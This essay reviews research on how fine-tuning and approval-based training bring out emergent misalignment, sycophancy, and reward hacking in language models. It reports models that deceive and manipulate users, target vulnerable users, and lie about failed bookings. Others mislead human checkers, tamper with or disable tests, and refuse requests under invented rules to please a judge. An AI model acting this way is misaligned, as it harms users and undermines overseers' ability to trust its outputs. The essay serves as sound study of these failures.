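Fine-tuning can bring out behavior that measurements under ordinary prompts miss. For example, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on insecure code and it became broadly malicious, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The model's harmful answers went far beyond anything in the fine-tuning examples, so they must have come partly from what it had already learned.

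Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of misaligned answers in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They trained four instruction-tuned models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 17 to 35 percent of the time. After training on good advice in the same fields, the rate was never above 0.42 percent. Each figure comes from 240 answers, so even a model that gave no misaligned answers could have a true rate of about 1.2 percent.

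Vetter and colleagues next compared the networks' internal features, patterns of activity that often correspond to recognizable ideas. Harmful training strengthened features related to manipulation, sarcasm and evading restrictions, and weakened features related to refusal and safety. In Gemma 3 27B, artificially strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time without harmful training. Strengthening a feature they labelled "Machiavellian Strategist" raised the rate to 16 percent in a Qwen model.

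Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features. Many of the strongest matches were about villains, domination and coercive control. Others had little in common except a mocking or cynical tone. These matches suggest where the features came from but don't prove it, because the web documents were a substitute for the four models' training text, which the developers haven't published.

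Their last experiment is some evidence against the idea that human text is enough. They trained models on the human-written documents they had found. Even when they reformatted the documents as answers to questions, the highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6 percent, from a model whose answers were incoherent 32 percent of the time. When they trained on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote on the same themes, the rate reached 10.4 percent and most answers remained coherent. Vetter and colleagues suggest that pretraining may create the harmful persona and that the question-and-answer examples attach it to the assistant. The human documents might describe that persona without indicating that the assistant has it.

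Other findings are consistent with emergent misalignment originating in pretraining. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found it in models that had never had safety training, so it can't be only a loss of learned refusals. They also produced it with reinforcement learning, and reversed it by training on a few hundred harmless examples. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), a pretrained model's internal activity on a test question helps predict how misaligned its answer will be after narrow fine-tuning. Still, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason narrow fine-tuning generalizes so broadly as contested. It also notes that training on insecure code tends to produce attempts to gain control and violations of privacy, while training on bad advice tends to produce harmful recommendations.

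These experiments show that a small amount of training can bring out harmful characters that ordinary prompts rarely reveal. They don't show that training on approval would select those characters, since in most of the experiments the researchers deliberately trained on bad answers. They also don't show how many nats the change requires. If harmful answers start at 0.42 percent, reaching 35 percent takes at least 1.3 nats, but the models may have moved much further.

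### Changing what the base model reads

If manipulative behaviour comes partly from pretraining text, developers could try to reduce it by changing that text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with text about AI. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens, then gave the models thousands of scenarios covering deception, sycophancy and other risks, each with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. They wanted to measure what they call the alignment prior, the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when it plays a particular persona, such as an AI assistant.

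A model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time. Removing most discussion of AI lowered this to 31 percent, and adding invented documents about AI systems that behave well lowered it to 9 percent. The invented documents made up about 1 percent of the training text. On scenarios they didn't cover, the rate fell from 40 to 6 percent. Adding documents about misbehaving AI had a weaker effect, raising the rate from 45 to 51 percent on the scenarios they covered and leaving it at 40 percent on the others.

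Adding good examples worked better than censorship, perhaps because the examples often showed an AI system considering a harmful action and rejecting it. A model trained on almost no text about AI has no such examples to follow. Adding the good examples only in the last tenth of pretraining still produced most of the benefit.

Part of the difference survived later fine-tuning. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with added good examples chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, against 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra stories about bad AI also ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on more bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. If so, a higher starting probability of bad behaviour doesn't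 always lead to a worse assistant.

The models chose between two prepared options rather than writing answers, so these percentages don't directly give the probability that an assistant will deceive someone. If they did, lowering the rate from 45 to 9 percent would add only modest protection under a KL limit. Making the behaviour certain requires a KL divergence of at least 0.8 nats when it starts at 45 percent and 2.4 nats when it starts at 9 percent. Evaluators who consistently preferred the misaligned action could soon undo the improvement. Tice and colleagues also found that their changes to pretraining did not prevent emergent misalignment.

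## What training on human approval has selected

Evidence on whether training for approval makes manipulative answers common comes from human preference data, models trained on the approval of simulated users, an update to ChatGPT, and a study in which people checked a model's answers. These cases differ in how common the behaviour was before this training, how much optimization developers applied, and whether the answers influenced real people or only simulated ones.

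### What people and reward models prefer

A reward model learns from human choices, so it can learn to favour agreement if people do. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined data Anthropic had collected on which answers people preferred. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of a person's choice. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one. A preference for agreeable answers doesn't show that the answers changed anyone's beliefs.

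Sharma and colleagues then optimized answers against the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. In best-of-n sampling with n up to 32, the ordinary reward model picked more sycophantic answers than a "non-sycophantic" version of it did. Best-of-32 has a KL divergence of at most 2.5 nats and can't make any answer more than 32 times as likely, so the sycophantic answers were already fairly common. They also followed an assistant through reinforcement learning. As training went on, the assistant became more likely to praise work that users said they liked and to repeat users' mistakes.

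### Why training amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace the effect to a correlation that exists before preference training. If a model's answers that endorse the user's view already tend to earn higher rewards, training makes endorsement more common. The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty implies the same. With λ defined as 1/β, λ = 0 gives the reference model, and a larger λ means a weaker penalty.

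1. The optimal policy gives answer y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) exp(λ r(y)). As λ increases, the logarithm of that probability changes at the rate r(y) − r̄, where r̄ is the policy's current average reward.
2. Let q be the share of answers that agree with the user, and r_A their average reward. Adding up the changes for all agreeing answers, q changes at the rate q(r_A − r̄).
3. The overall average r̄ equals q r_A + (1 − q) r_B, where r_B is the average reward of the other answers. Substituting this gives a rate of **q(1 − q)(r_A − r_B)**.

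At the start of training, the model begins to agree with users more often if the reference model's agreeing answers score better on average than its other answers. Training doesn't have to find an exceptional answer for this to happen.

Stronger optimization can increase sycophancy even when mild optimization reduces it. Suppose the reference model agrees with users 10 percent of the time. One in ten of its agreeing answers is charming and scores 3, the rest score 0, and every other answer scores 1. Agreeing answers average only 0.3, so mild training discourages them, and at β = 2 the optimal policy agrees 8 percent of the time. At β = 0.5 it agrees 38 percent of the time, and at β = 0.3 about 90 percent, because stronger optimization makes the high-scoring charming answers much more likely. A developer who tested only the lightly trained model would conclude that training reduces sycophancy.

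Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that also uses KL divergence, but measures it from the policy that ordinary training would produce. Among all policies that agree with users no more often than the model did before training, they choose the one closest to that policy. This removes the increase in agreement while preserving as much as possible of what training achieved. The developer must name the unwanted behaviour in advance, whereas a KL penalty discourages every change.

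*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy. Labelers who are asked which response is better have to reduce many considerations to one choice, and agreement with the user still influences that choice because it looks like quality. The argument explains why agreement might earn reward, but it doesn't show that preference training must increase sycophancy in practice.

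### How much preference training adds

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three recent families of open models whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. They measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, how often it echoed a user's stated opinion, and how often it flattered users who asked for advice. Other language models judged the answers. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers after instruction tuning and after preference training.

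| Model | Abandoning correct answers | Echoing opinions | Flattering in advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 53.4 → 48.0 | 91.8 → 91.8 | 76.6 → 74.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 60.5 → 63.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 83.9 → 87.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 50.9 → 45.1 | 84.8 → 92.0 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the sycophancy rate in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it in four others. Even the largest increase, from 84.8 to 92 percent, requires a KL divergence of only about 0.02 nats. Keeping the policy close to these instruction-tuned models would therefore have preserved their sycophancy.

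Yang and colleagues looked for a source of sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that made the model more sycophantic when they strengthened it and less when they weakened it, then measured how strongly each dataset activated that direction. In two of the three model families, preference data activated it about as strongly as instruction-tuning data did. But there was far more instruction-tuning data, and it included the four datasets that activated the direction most strongly in each family. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these results are correlational, so they don't prove that the datasets caused the sycophancy.

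Later training stages other than preference training can also matter. OLMo 3 echoed opinions 81.8 percent of the time after preference training, and 93.5 percent after a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Other studies have reached different conclusions about preference training. Yao and colleagues cite a comparison of 17 models, which reports that alignment tuning amplifies sycophancy, while greater size and reasoning training make models more resistant to it. They also cite a study in which 11 models protected users' self-image 45 percentage points more often than people did and, in 48 percent of moral conflicts, supported whichever side the user took. That study found that preference datasets reward such answers. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that models may already give them before preference training begins.

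None of these benchmarks shows that a model manipulated anyone, since agreeing with a user isn't always manipulative. A better test of the oracle argument would start with a model that rarely misbehaves and reward it only for human approval.

### Training on the approval of simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran such a test. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open assistant that its developer, Meta, had already trained for safety, and rewarded it for satisfying users. Another language model played the users. There were four settings:

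- **Therapy.** A user describes a temptation, such as drinking or theft, and wants the assistant's support for giving in to it.
- **Booking.** The assistant tries to book a ticket or a table and receives an error message that the user can't see.
- **Advice.** A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and decides after hearing from the assistant.
- **Politics.** A user asks a question that reveals a political position.

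The researchers trained the model with an iterated version of Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO). Preference methods usually need two answers to the same prompt, but KTO needs only a good or bad label for each answer, which suits the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chat product. Each round worked as follows:

1. The current policy held 160 conversations per environment.
2. The simulated user rated the assistant's replies from 1 to 10.
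3. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs up, and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. The researchers discarded the rest.
4. KTO made the replies in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely, and the next round began with the updated policy.

KTO's training objective includes a pull towards a reference model. For a reply labelled good, let ℓ be the log ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's. KTO raises σ(β(ℓ − z)), where z is an estimate of the policy's overall KL divergence and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Because σ flattens out for large inputs, the pressure to make a reply more likely fades as ℓ grows. Williams and colleagues set β to 0.1, which makes the pressure fade slowly. It is still 79 percent of its maximum when ℓ is 10 nats above z, and 18 percent when ℓ is 30 nats above z. They report no measured KL distance,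 and their description of the algorithm doesn't specify whether the reference was the original assistant or the previous round's policy, so we can't tell from the experiment how many nats the harmful behaviour required.

Before training, the model showed almost no problem behaviour, except in some advice conversations and in its high level of political agreement. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In therapy conversations, the model encouraged drug use, violence and theft. It told a pharmacist who was considering selling medication to pay for lottery tickets that this would be borrowing rather than stealing, and advised her on keeping the stock records in order. In booking conversations, it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. In advice conversations, it left out the risks, and many more of the simulated users took the harmful action.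 Versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful.

In 800 conversations (five rounds of 160), a reply with a constant probability of one in 1,000 would have a 55 percent chance of appearing at least once, but one with a probability of one in 100,000 would have less than a 1 percent chance. So the most extreme replies probably developed from milder ones that training had rewarded first. Williams and colleagues also suggest that KTO is good at finding subtle changes that raise reward. A policy that exactly reproduced the best sixteenth of its own answers in each of five rounds could make a behaviour about a million times as likely, at a KL distance of 13.9 nats from where it began.

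On the selection view, this looks like a series of small selections that added up to a large effect. The resulting behaviour was also already common in people, who encourage their friends' bad habits and lie about work they failed to do. Training didn't have to create a new kind of manipulation to produce an assistant that nobody would want to release.

### Targeting the users who reward it

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of users. Vulnerable users rewarded encouragement, and the others rewarded advice against the harmful behaviour. The assistant received notes about each user, which for vulnerable users mentioned traits such as depending heavily on the chatbot. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. (A change confined to 2 percent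 of prompts adds little to the average KL divergence.)

The model learned to target vulnerable users even when the notes didn't mention vulnerability. In one version, half the users were vulnerable, and the notes differed only in saying that these users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red faster than it had learned to target vulnerable users with the original notes. In another version, both groups began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It gave harmful replies in 75 percent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 percent of those with other users.

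Ordinary testing mostly missed these changes. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on two sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues and on a test of toxic language. When 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the difference from the original model disappeared. The tests contained few of the cues that triggered the harmful replies, so a tester would have needed prompts like those in training to find them.

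As one of two kinds of safeguard, Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75 percent of the data, the therapy model still learned to give harmful encouragement. Its scores on the public tests improved, which could give a developer false confidence.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini judge conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They compared four versions of this filter, including one with a long list of ethical rules and one that reused the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best. In therapy and politics, the filter let through mostly borderline conversations, and training on those could still make the model consistently harmful. In booking, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead talked users out of booking, for instance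 by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The judge often failed to flag this as manipulation, even though its instructions listed hiding errors from the user as deceptive.

### Did the experiment assume its result?

A sceptic can object that the researchers built the simulated users to reward this behaviour, and the prompts support this. For one group of therapy users, the researchers told the rating model that the user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". In the booking setting, they wrote in the instructions that the user doesn't like errors, and they told the assistant that users wouldn't know about an error unless the assistant mentioned it. In the advice setting, users who took the harmful action always had a good experience, which Williams and colleagues themselves call unrealistic.

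The experiment assumes, as the oracle argument does, that a misleading answer scores best, and tests whether training then produces such answers. It is good evidence that a simple method with little exploration can overcome earlier safety training when harmful answers earn more approval, but it provides no evidence about how often real people would approve of those answers.

Williams and colleagues defend the simulation as plausible for a minority of users. People may approve of validation because it feels good immediately, or because they can't see what the assistant did on their behalf. The 2 percent result means such users wouldn't have to be typical. But the simulated minority was unusually consistent, and in most settings the same model that the researchers were training played the users. Real ratings are noisier, and many people never leave any.

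The model also influenced only simulated users. In the advice setting, another language model estimated how likely the user was to take the harmful action, and the program used that estimate to pick the outcome at random. A sentence that changes this estimate might have no effect on a person. Williams and colleagues didn't run the equivalent experiment with real users, which would have been expensive and ethically difficult.

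### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which real users' approval contributed to sycophancy in a deployed assistant. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which it said made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI hadn't intended this, and began withdrawing the update on April 28.

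In an earlier statement, reproduced in the post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. It said that for this update it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This is one of the weaknesses Williams and colleagues had listed the year before, warning that users may approve of an answer before its bad effects appear.

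The episode answers part of the sceptic's objection, because OpenAI didn't design its users to reward flattery. It is weaker evidence about the mechanism, because OpenAI changed a commercial product and then explained what it thought had gone wrong, rather than running a controlled comparison of training with and without user ratings. The update also strengthened an existing tendency towards sycophancy rather than introducing one.

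GPT-4o's weights aren't public, so outside researchers can't measure how many nats the change involved. A KL penalty, if OpenAI used one, might not have measured that change either. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes OpenAI's explanation that these updates start from a pretrained base model and then go through supervised fine-tuning. A penalty in that process would compare the new policy with a reference model from the same process, not with the assistant people were using the week before.

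Real people read these answers, but describing them doesn't measure their effect. Yang and colleagues mention cases that people have linked to sycophantic chatbots, including reinforced delusions and a teenager's suicide. Some of these cases led to lawsuits against OpenAI. The reported links don't establish how much the chatbots' answers contributed, or whether training on approval produced those answers.

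### Answers that mislead people who check them

Someone who enjoys flattery may not be trying to judge whether an answer is correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied people who were trying to, and paid them more for correct judgments. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question. In a programming task, the model wrote code to solve a problem. The evaluators were 10 programming students, who had ten minutes per question and could run the code.

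The researchers fine-tuned two models with about 7 billion parameters to imitate good answers, then trained them with reinforcement learning. For reading, they used a reward model trained either on judgements of similar arguments or on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models. For programming, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

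Reinforcement learning raised approval but barely changed how often the answers were correct. The last two columns below give the percentage of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
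| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The reading model already invented evidence before this training, but evaluators often found its inventions nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, its inventions were more convincing and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' tests despite being wrong. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set, compared with 58.3 percent for the original model's program.

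Wen and colleagues report no KL coefficient, so it is unclear how strongly they optimized their models. Among wrong answers, raising acceptance from 41.0 to 65.1 percent requires a KL divergence of at least about 0.12 nats. A tight KL limit would probably not have prevented an effect of this size. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the models answered correctly more often and misled people much less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was responsible.

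Researchers disagree about whether this flaw was realistic. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Carroll had also helped lead the study with simulated users.) They found that the code cut the reading passages so short that the policy lacked enough information to determine the answer in 86 to 88 percent of examples. The reward models did not receive the passage at all, so the reward did not distinguish true arguments from plausible but false ones. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained policy chose the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

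Chandna and colleagues corrected these problems and repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy remained close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on details of the setup. For programming, they found that the setup had cut off about 35 percent of the prompts and limited the code to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

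Wen and colleagues disagree that these were mistakes. In a reply published with an earlier version of the critique *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they argue that many companies have to shorten long texts during training, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates people who don't have time to read it. But their original paper mentions neither choice and presents the setup as standard practice.

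The critique doesn't overturn the results with human evaluators, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat that part of the study or retrain the programming model. People did accept more wrong answers from these models, which shows what can happen when a model can't find the right answer and its evaluator can't check it, so that sounding right is the only way to earn more reward. The results can't show how often ordinary training has this effect. An advanced oracle's evaluators might be just as unable to check its answers, but the oracle would often find the right answer, and training could then reward it for giving that answer persuasively.

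## What training against automated scoring has selected

When a program scores a model's answers, researchers can often check separately whether the high-scoring answers are good, and so count how often the model exploits the scoring before and after training. Nobody can count manipulation as reliably, so automated scoring is a cleaner test of the selection view, which predicts that training mostly amplifies exploits the model already produces.

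### Learning to exploit from a few examples

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked models to solve an arithmetic puzzle by combining a list of numbers to reach a target. One file held the puzzle and the model's solution, and another held the test that decided the reward. The model could edit both files, so it could earn the reward either by solving the puzzle or by tampering. A separate check that didn't affect the reward identified the correct solutions.

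The researchers first trained eight instruction-tuned models with reinforcement learning. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to exploit the test. The other six got better at the puzzle.

For the models that hadn't learned to exploit the test, the researchers then added a stage of instruction tuning before reinforcement learning. The data came from o4-mini, an OpenAI model that sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. Following common practice, they kept every solution that passed the test, about 15,600, of which about 1.2 percent were exploits. After this tuning, the models still almost never exploited the test. But during reinforcement learning, many began to do so within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B ended up exploiting the test on 96 percent of puzzles. When the researchers removed the exploits from the data and repeated the process with this model, its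 exploitation rate stayed near zero.

This supports the selection view because the reward and the opportunities to cheat were the same with and without the examples. A system that searched for the highest-scoring answer wherever it lay wouldn't have needed them. The examples may also have influenced which exploit the model used. Qwen2.5-7B almost always disabled the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had seen no examples, changed the puzzle to fit an answer it could compute. (These are different models, so the examples may not be the only reason.)

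A KL limit would have given little protection after the tuning. If a model starts by exploiting the test 1.2 percent of the time, reaching 96 percent requires a KL divergence of only about 4.1 nats.

The same examples affected models very differently. Llama 3.1 8B never learned to exploit the test, and Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B did so less than 20 percent of the time. In a further experiment with three small models, Khalifa and colleagues used sets of 2,000 examples in which 5, 10 or 20 percent were exploits. Exploitation started latest with the 5 percent set. With that set, it also levelled off at a lower rate in two of the models, but Llama 3.2 3B reached about 80 percent with all three sets.

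One of their findings doesn't fit the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, which preserves the odds between equally rewarded answers to a prompt. A correct solution and an exploit earn the same reward, yet some models switched from correct solutions to exploits. This is probably because rewarding an answer to one puzzle also changes the model's answers to others, and an exploit that works on every puzzle earns reward even on the many the model can't solve.

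### Why the starting rate is not enough

If training only amplified the exploits a model already produced, exploits should become common sooner in a model that used them more often at the start. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) tested this with 325 training runs on programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. The runs covered two exploits, supplying one's own test and writing code that worked only for the examples shown in the problem. The study recorded the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers were exploits.

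Models with a higher starting rate sometimes took longer to reach this point. Even from the same starting model, the timing depended heavily on how the researchers ran the training:

- **Samples per prompt.** Drawing more answers to each problem tended to bring exploitation forward, since a rare exploit was more likely to appear and earn reward.
- **Prompt order.** Exploitation came earlier when training moved from easy problems to hard ones than under many other orders. The researchers suggest that grouping the hard problems together leaves few correct answers to compete with the exploits.
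- **Learning rate.** Changing how far each update moved the model also changed the timing.

Repeated runs with identical settings also differed, because each run sampled different answers by chance. A rare shortcut could also overtake a more common one. With the second exploit, many early answers passed the visible examples by being partly right. Answers that just listed the expected outputs were much rarer at first but eventually dominated.

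Deng and colleagues built a simulator to predict the timing before training starts. It ignores the network's weights and follows only how likely each behaviour is on each prompt:

1. Sample answers from the starting model, and estimate the probability that its answer to each prompt will be correct, an exploit or something else.
2. Draw simulated answers from these probabilities, using the prompt order and number of samples planned for the real training.
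3. Compare each answer's reward with the average for its prompt, and use the results to update the probabilities for every prompt.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to the end of training, then run the whole simulation 100 times to get a range of outcomes.

In simplified form, the update in step 3 is

new probability ∝ a · (old probability) + b.

The factor a strengthens or weakens what the model already does on a prompt. The term b carries over the effect of rewards on other prompts. If b were zero, a behaviour with zero probability on a prompt could never appear there, just as in the formula for the optimal policy. With b above zero, an exploit can spread to problems on which the model had never used it. (The full version applies the update to log odds.)

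The researchers estimated a and b from ten runs of the smaller model and predicted the timing for the larger one under eight training set-ups. The predicted median was off by 11.3 percent on average, compared with 23.5 percent for an estimate from five real runs of the same set-up. The rank correlation between predicted and actual timing was 0.85. One set-up, with a lower learning rate, had zero error by both methods, probably because exploits never became dominant and the researchers recorded the last step instead. Without that set-up, the average error of the predictions would be 12.9 percent.

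They also used the simulator to choose four new prompt orders. In real training, these delayed the takeover by 97 percent on average compared with four standard orders. But the simulator needs example runs in which the same exploit has already spread, so developers can't use it to anticipate an exploit they have never seen.

### How often the evaluator accepts an exploit

A behaviour's starting rate doesn't measure how reliably it earns reward. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) measured both. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with another language model judging whether each answer was correct. Such judges sometimes accept answers with no content, such as a single bracket. For 14 kinds of empty answer, they measured how often the model gave it before training and how often the judge accepted it.

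The product of the two rates determines how much reward an exploit earns at first. Suppose 2 percent of answers use an exploit and the judge accepts 60 percent of those. In a training step with 256 answers, about three answers that use the exploit will earn reward.

Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first exploit to spread was the one with the highest product of starting rate and judge acceptance rate. The acceptance rate alone correctly predicted the first exploit to spread in six runs, and the starting rate alone did so in two.

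These runs started with artificially high rates of empty answers because the researchers had added examples of them to the model's fine-tuning data. The original model gave empty answers 19 times in 174,760, or about once in 9,200. At that rate, an exploit would appear about eight times in the 76,800 answers sampled in each run. No exploit spread in the runs without added examples, and each exploit that spread in other runs had been rewarded at least 234 times beforehand. A few appearances may therefore not be enough for training to amplify a behaviour.

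Training can produce these exploits without such help. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that the weakness was first discovered when a training run collapsed.

The product predicted only which exploit would spread first. In several runs, another exploit that the judge accepted more often later replaced the first one, because once an exploit makes up most of the answers, only a kind of answer with a higher acceptance rate can score above average. Longer training therefore moved the model towards higher-scoring answers, as the oracle argument would suggest, but only among answers that it still gave. In one run, the exploit with the higher acceptance rate never took over because it had already disappeared from the model's answers. Lyu and colleagues used no KL penalty, so this limit came from what the model happened to sample.

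### Exploits spread where honest answers fail

In the same experiments, exploits spread only on hard problems. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), helps explain why. GRPO draws several answers to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each one's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If a fraction q of eight answers earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each rewarded answer gets a relative score of

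√[ 7(1 − q) / (8q) ].

If an exploit is the only one of eight answers to earn reward, its score is about 2.5. If six of the eight earn reward, each of those six scores only 0.54. Training therefore reinforces an exploit much more strongly when the model rarely succeeds honestly.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found a similar pattern in 13 finished models working on tasks such as cleaning data and analysing logs. All 13 exploited the scoring more often on harder versions of the tasks, although the opportunities to cheat were the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did so on the standard versions but did on 1.8 percent of the harder ones, an increase too small to be significant by itself.

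The benchmark also compares two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on imitating examples, exploited the scoring in 0.6 percent of cases overall, and in 0.4 to 0.8 percent depending on the type of task. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, did so in 13.9 percent overall, and in 12 to 16 percent depending on the type of task. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the overall rates don't overlap.

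Thaman warns that the models differed in their whole post-training, so we can't attribute the gap to reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek-V3 also wasn't the starting point for R1-Zero. Without the base model's exploitation rate, we can't tell how much reinforcement learning raised exploitation in R1-Zero and how much imitation lowered it in DeepSeek-V3.

Comparing a trained model with its starting point avoids this problem. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, using models that answer questions about images. One of their rewards strongly favoured refusing to answer, and up to 48 percent of the trained models' answers exploited it. They conclude that reinforcement learning creates new failures rather than just inheriting them, because exploits were especially common where the trained model outscored the starting model. But the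 same pattern would appear if training had only made the models refuse more often than they already did. The result shows that training made the models worse, but not that it created a new kind of failure.

### What a stronger KL penalty did

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested directly whether a KL penalty prevents exploitation. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems where the model could supply its own test, as in one of the *SimHack* environments. Training lasted 200 updates, with 16 answers to each of 16 problems per update. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.05, fifty times the usual weight in the *SimHack* runs. They tested the trained models under four different system prompts (general instructions placed before the user's question).

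They also tried a narrower penalty that measured KL divergence only on answers given without a system prompt. During training, every problem came with a system prompt telling the model that it was an expert programmer, so the penalty didn't directly restrict the answers that earned reward.

| Training | Accuracy with the training prompt | Accuracy with a prompt forbidding exploits | Exploitation across four prompts |
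|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 39.3% | 0% |
| No KL penalty | 45.4% | 44.0% | 42–55% |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 39.6% | 0% |
| Narrower KL penalty | 44.2% | 44.9% | 0–0.2% |

The ordinary penalty eliminated exploitation but also most of the improvement in accuracy, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that it worked largely by preventing useful change. The exact size of the lost improvement is uncertain because accuracy varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points for training without a penalty. With no system prompt, there was no improvement to lose, because unpenalized training hadn't raised accuracy. The paper gives results for only one weight of the ordinary penalty, and a smaller weight might have prevented exploitation while preserving more of the improvement.

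The formula for the optimal policy suggests that the penalty delayed exploitation without removing the incentive for it. An exploit scored 3 points more than code that ran but failed the tests. At β = 0.05, this advantage would multiply the odds of the exploit by e⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶, so the optimal policy would still exploit almost every problem that the model couldn't solve. GRPO rescales rewards, so this number isn't exact, but it is so large that training probably stopped well short of the optimum after 200 updates.

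The narrower penalty did better with little apparent downside. The researchers suggest that it discouraged exploits in every context, so training sampled and rewarded fewer of them. If so, which prompts developers use to measure KL divergence may matter as much as the weight of the penalty. This evidence comes from one small model and one exploit that is easy to recognize.

### Answers that sway a language-model judge

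An empty answer that a judge accepts is evaluator-steering, but it wouldn't mislead a person. Liu, Yu and colleagues found behavior closer to manipulation in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer ordinary requests, with another language model scoring each answer from 0 to 9. They had trained some versions of this judge to imitate only the scores of gpt-oss-120b, a stronger open model from OpenAI, and others to imitate its written reasoning too.

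When the judge scored answers without reasoning first, its scores for the policy kept rising while those from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. When the judge reasoned first, both scores rose, but the policy had learned to refuse requests, cite an invented rule that forbade them, and add an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. The judge's instructions already included a rule against answers designed to win high scores.

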